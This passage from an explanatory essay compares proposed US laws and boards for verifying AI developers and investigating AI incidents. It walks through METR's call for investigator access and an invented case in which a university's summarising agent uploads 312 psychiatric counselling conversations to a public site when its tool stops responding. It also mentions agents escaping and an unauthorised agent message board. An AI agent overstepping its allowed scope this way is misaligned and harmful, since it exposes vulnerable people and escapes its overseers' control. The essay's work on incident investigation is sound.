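The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give much of the checking to private organisations. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill in the US House of Representatives in July. It would require the largest AI developers to hire an "independent verification organization" licensed by the Commerce Department. The requirement would apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, probably about five companies.

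To get a licence, an organisation would have to describe the technical qualifications of its staff and any subcontractors, and show that it was independent of the AI industry. Commerce officials, like Goldman's novice, might not be able to judge those qualifications. To address this, the bill provides for panels of experts on particular risks to advise on who should get or lose a licence.

A verifier could subcontract part of an assessment to specialists but would stay responsible for all of it. A senior person would have to certify in each report that the verifier was qualified to do the work. This would give the verifier a reason to think about what it doesn't know, although people are poor judges of this.

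The verifier would have much better access than METR and Redwood had at OpenAI. The developer would have to provide unredacted records and access to staff and systems on request, and the verifier would have to describe any significant limits on its access in its report. It would report at least every six months, and officials could order an extra report after a serious incident.

The main conflict of interest is that the developer chooses its verifier, and a developer with several to choose from will be tempted to pick the most lenient. To counter this, the bill would revoke a verifier's licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the failure, recommended an adequate fix and seen the developer ignore it. This would deter leniency, but it could also lead verifiers to protect themselves by reporting every weakness they could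 think of. Officials who can't rank the weaknesses would then struggle to tell which ones mattered. Herley's argument about security requirements suggests that such a list would keep growing.

Somewhat smaller developers would need only an annual audit. Auditors would need "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in the safety of advanced models. On a plain reading, the bill doesn't require those experts to work on the audit, though the report would have to list everyone who did. The developer could make auditors work on its premises and restrict their note-taking. Neither party could have a financial interest in the other, which might raise questions about arrangements such as METR's free use of OpenAI's models.

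None of these requirements calls for a background in ethics. The verifiers would assess "catastrophic" risks, which the bill defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A leak of the conversations in the counselling study would be far below that threshold, even if it badly hurt the volunteers.

### Objections to the FRONTIER Act

*Congress moves at tech pace*, a July 2026 post from the Canary Institute, welcomes much of the bill but argues that it does too little to ensure incidents are investigated. Developers would have 72 hours to report an incident, but the bill specifies little about what the report must contain and gives the officials who receive it no subpoena power.

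This criticism is fair for most developers but too strong for the largest few, because officials could order a licensed verifier to assess them after an incident, and the verifier would have a right to see the evidence. Officials could then ask for the unredacted report and the material behind it. This depends on a suitable verifier being available, and a requirement for regular assessments might not take effect until 18 months after the bill became law. The bill would also require the Government Accountability Office to report every year on whether there were enough verifiers and whether they were independent in practice.

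The post's objection about staffing is harder to answer. The bill would create an Under Secretary for AI Security, with no fixed term or Senate confirmation, but it appropriates no money. Without a budget, the office would have to review technical qualifications, read assessments and decide when an incident needed more work. It would also have to compete with AI companies and the verifiers themselves for staff.

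The bill doesn't protect whistleblowers either. An employee could report an incident confidentially, but the bill would not stop the company from firing them for it. This matters for expertise because a company's engineers may be the only people who both saw a warning and understood it.

The biggest political dispute is about state law. As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The Canary Institute's post lists laws in California, New York and Illinois that the bill would override. The Illinois law was the first state law to require annual independent audits of the most advanced models, according to ML Strategies. Lieu would reject a bill that prevented states from going further than the federal government. In November, Trahan published an outline that would let states keep stricter laws,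 but Broadband Breakfast reported that no revised bill had followed.

### Proposed government boards

Senator Mark Warner's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*, introduced in July, would create an AI Risk Board within NIST, the US standards agency. The secretaries of commerce and the treasury would each choose at least one member, as would the heads of NIST, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Security Agency. The commerce secretary would also appoint outside experts, some of them from AI companies.

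The board would work out how to evaluate dangerous capabilities and write best practices, but it would not investigate incidents. NIST would separately collect voluntary incident reports from organisations, identify the causes and put suitable cases in a public database. Because reporting would be voluntary, NIST might have to identify causes without the logs or the model's reasoning, which companies have good reasons to keep private.

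Nearly all the categories of outside member are technical, but the secretary could also appoint people with other useful knowledge, such as an ethicist. Members would have to disclose their financial ties and stay out of decisions from which they or their employer would "directly and materially benefit". Someone from one AI company might still be able to vote for an evaluation that a rival's models were likely to fail, because the benefit would be indirect. Members would also need a Top Secret clearance, which would shrink the pool of experts. Wheeler warned of the same problem with the draft law for the cyber board.

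Senator Ed Markey's proposal, introduced in September, would create a board more like the NTSB. Johnson reports that the president would appoint five members for five-year terms, with Senate confirmation and no more than three from one party. The board could subpoena witnesses and would not assign legal blame. Its staff would include engineers, malware analysts and digital forensic experts. It would publish its findings and take anonymous reports of near misses, according to ExecutiveGov.

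Such a staff would be well equipped to find out how an agent escaped. The board would also need someone to interpret the agent's reasoning and someone to ask managers why they had ignored an alarm. It could hire them, and Markey's office wants investigations to cover organisational as well as technical causes. However, the board may not be able to review every attack. According to Johnson, it would review attacks by agents that affect federal systems or critical infrastructure, and a platform for sharing AI models may not count as either.

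Five-year terms might also protect members less than they appear to. The Canary Institute notes in its post that a Supreme Court decision in June 2026 ended removal protections for agency officials, so a president could perhaps replace the members during an inconvenient investigation.

The newest proposal, the ROOT CAUSE Act, would put a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA. Representatives Morgan Luttrell and Ritchie Torres introduced it on 18 November. The board would look for the causes of major incidents without regulating anyone or assigning liability, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*. It would need a majority vote to open an investigation. This might prevent politically motivated investigations, but most members would have to recognise an incident's importance before anyone had investigated it. They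 could easily have considered an unauthorised message board used by AI agents too minor to investigate.

ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* describes a companion bill, the BRIDGE AI Act, which would create a pilot programme to bring AI specialists to CISA from national laboratories, universities and companies. The bill has attracted less attention than the new boards, but it may do more to narrow the expertise gap because its whole purpose is to recruit specialists.

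The table compares the FRONTIER Act's verifiers with Warner's and Markey's boards.

| Proposal | Who would do the work | Who appoints them | Access | Limits on conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private organisations | Commerce licenses them; the developer chooses one | Unredacted records, staff and systems | Independence from the industry, disclosure of funding |
| Warner's board | Officials and outside technical experts | Agency heads and cabinet secretaries | Threat intelligence, classified if needed | Public disclosure, stepping aside |
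| Markey's board | Five members and a technical staff | The president, with Senate confirmation | Subpoenas | Limit on members from one party |

None of these bills has become law, and any that hasn't passed by early January 2027 will lapse with the current Congress, though sponsors can reintroduce them. Democrats will have majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate in the next Congress, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. That improves the chances for Markey's bill, although most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and then the president's signature. Some incoming committee leaders are reportedly trying to block a special AI panel in the House to protect their own committees' authority.

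*House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reports that House Democrats want new security rules for AI companies, while Republicans complain that the government isn't enforcing existing laws. Better enforcement of those laws would require many of the same investigators as new rules would.

### What investigators would need to see

A right to investigate is of little use if investigators can't get the evidence they need. Soon after the Hugging Face break-in, METR published a proposal on this, which The Decoder describes in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR thinks investigators should be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts or reconstruct the test, interview staff, and use AI to search the training data for similar incidents. For the deepest investigations,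 the company would retrain a model without some of its training data to see whether the behaviour disappeared.

METR and Redwood got only transcripts and interviews at OpenAI, so they could describe the agents' behaviour much better than they could explain its causes. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and wants narrower investigations early on so that the public gets basic facts sooner. METR has an interest in the proposal because it would probably do some of this work itself, but it's hard to see how anyone could find the causes with much less than a full investigation.

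Anthropic has agreed to let METR independently investigate four of its 2026 incidents, on terms that are better in at least one respect than those of the previous voluntary investigation. The agreement gives METR wide access, including to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. The incidents happened during cybersecurity tests that the models had been told were simulations, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. The same outside partner supplied all four tests, so an investigator would also want that company's settings and records, which Anthropic may not be able to provide.

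### A roster for an invented incident

Suppose the university running the counselling study uses an AI agent to summarise the volunteers' conversations. One Saturday night, the agent uploads 312 of them to a public file-sharing site, and a network engineer notices on Monday morning. The incident involves no critical infrastructure and is far too small to count as a catastrophe under the FRONTIER Act, so the university would probably have to find its own investigators.

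| Question | Specialist | Evidence needed | Likely conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| How did the records get out? | Digital forensics specialist | Network logs, the agent's permissions, the file-sharing site's download records | The university's IT staff set up the network |
| Why did the model do it? | Researcher who studies model behaviour | Full transcripts, the agent's instructions, the ability to run the model again | Many of these researchers work for AI companies or depend on them for access |
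| Who was harmed? | Ethics reviewer, with a clinician | Consent forms, the list of volunteers, a controlled look at the conversations | The ethics committee approved the study |
| What does the law require? | Privacy lawyer | Contracts, where the volunteers live, when each member of staff learned of the upload | The university's own lawyers have to defend it |
| Did management ignore warnings? | Investigator of organisational failures | Earlier alerts, emails, interviews, the rules on who can stop a study | Managers may choose and pay the investigator |

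The forensics specialist has to start first, because systems often delete old logs automatically. In this case, the network logs match the agent's transcript, so the agent doesn't seem to have falsified it. The agent could send files to any site on the IT department's approved list, which included the file-sharing site because another laboratory used it.

The behaviour researcher then runs the agent 100 times on invented conversations. In 30 runs the agent uploads them, always after the university's own summarising tool stops responding. When the researcher removes an instruction to finish by Monday, the agent uploads them in only four runs. The university can fix both the tool and the instruction. But it can't find out whether the model's developer rewarded this kind of workaround during training, and it should have asked for a contract that included help with incidents.

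The ethics reviewer also has to join at the start, because the investigation could expose the volunteers again. The forensics specialist might want to open all 312 conversations to check what leaked, but the volunteers agreed to let a research team read them and may not have agreed to an outside contractor. The reviewer might suggest that the specialist compare file names and sizes instead, and that one clinician bound by confidentiality read only the conversations that seem most likely to put someone in danger.

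The reviewer's judgement matters even more when the university tells people what happened. The forensics specialist would treat the 312 conversations as leaked files, but the reviewer would notice that one volunteer described a violent partner who might open a letter about the leak, and that others talked about relatives who had never agreed to take part. The reviewer can also judge whether the remaining volunteers need to give consent again before the study continues. Since the university's committee approved the study, the reviewer should come from another institution.

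The lawyer works out whom the university must notify and by when. If EU data protection law applies, the university normally has 72 hours after becoming aware of the leak to tell the regulator, so the deadline depends on whether it became aware through an automatic alert on Saturday or through the engineer on Monday. Liability for what an agent does is less settled. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, reports a debate over whether to rely on the main US computer crime law, consumer protection rules or new legislation. Here the agent used access it had been given, so privacy law is probably more relevant than hacking law.

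The organisational investigator finds that the monitoring system had flagged a small upload two weeks earlier. An IT technician followed the rules and closed the alert because the site was on the approved list. The technician had no way of knowing what the files contained. The investigator asks who did know, and finds that nobody had told the technician that the agent was handling psychiatric conversations. The investigator should report to the university's governing board, because the research office had been pressing for the study to finish early.

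A lead investigator would combine the findings. The lead should have had no part in approving, building or running the study. They should know enough about computer networks to question the forensics specialist, and enough about research ethics to understand why the reviewer objects to opening the files. Each specialist would write a report on the facts, and the lead would combine the reports into a single timeline, send contradictions back to the specialists and record any that remained.

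The most important finding in this case is that the consent form promised the conversations would never leave the university's computers, while the approved list allowed the agent to send them to a public website. The ethics committee had read the form and the IT department had the list, but nobody had seen both. The lead could recommend that every application to the committee include the list of sites the study's software can reach, and that a network engineer check it against the consent form before the committee votes.
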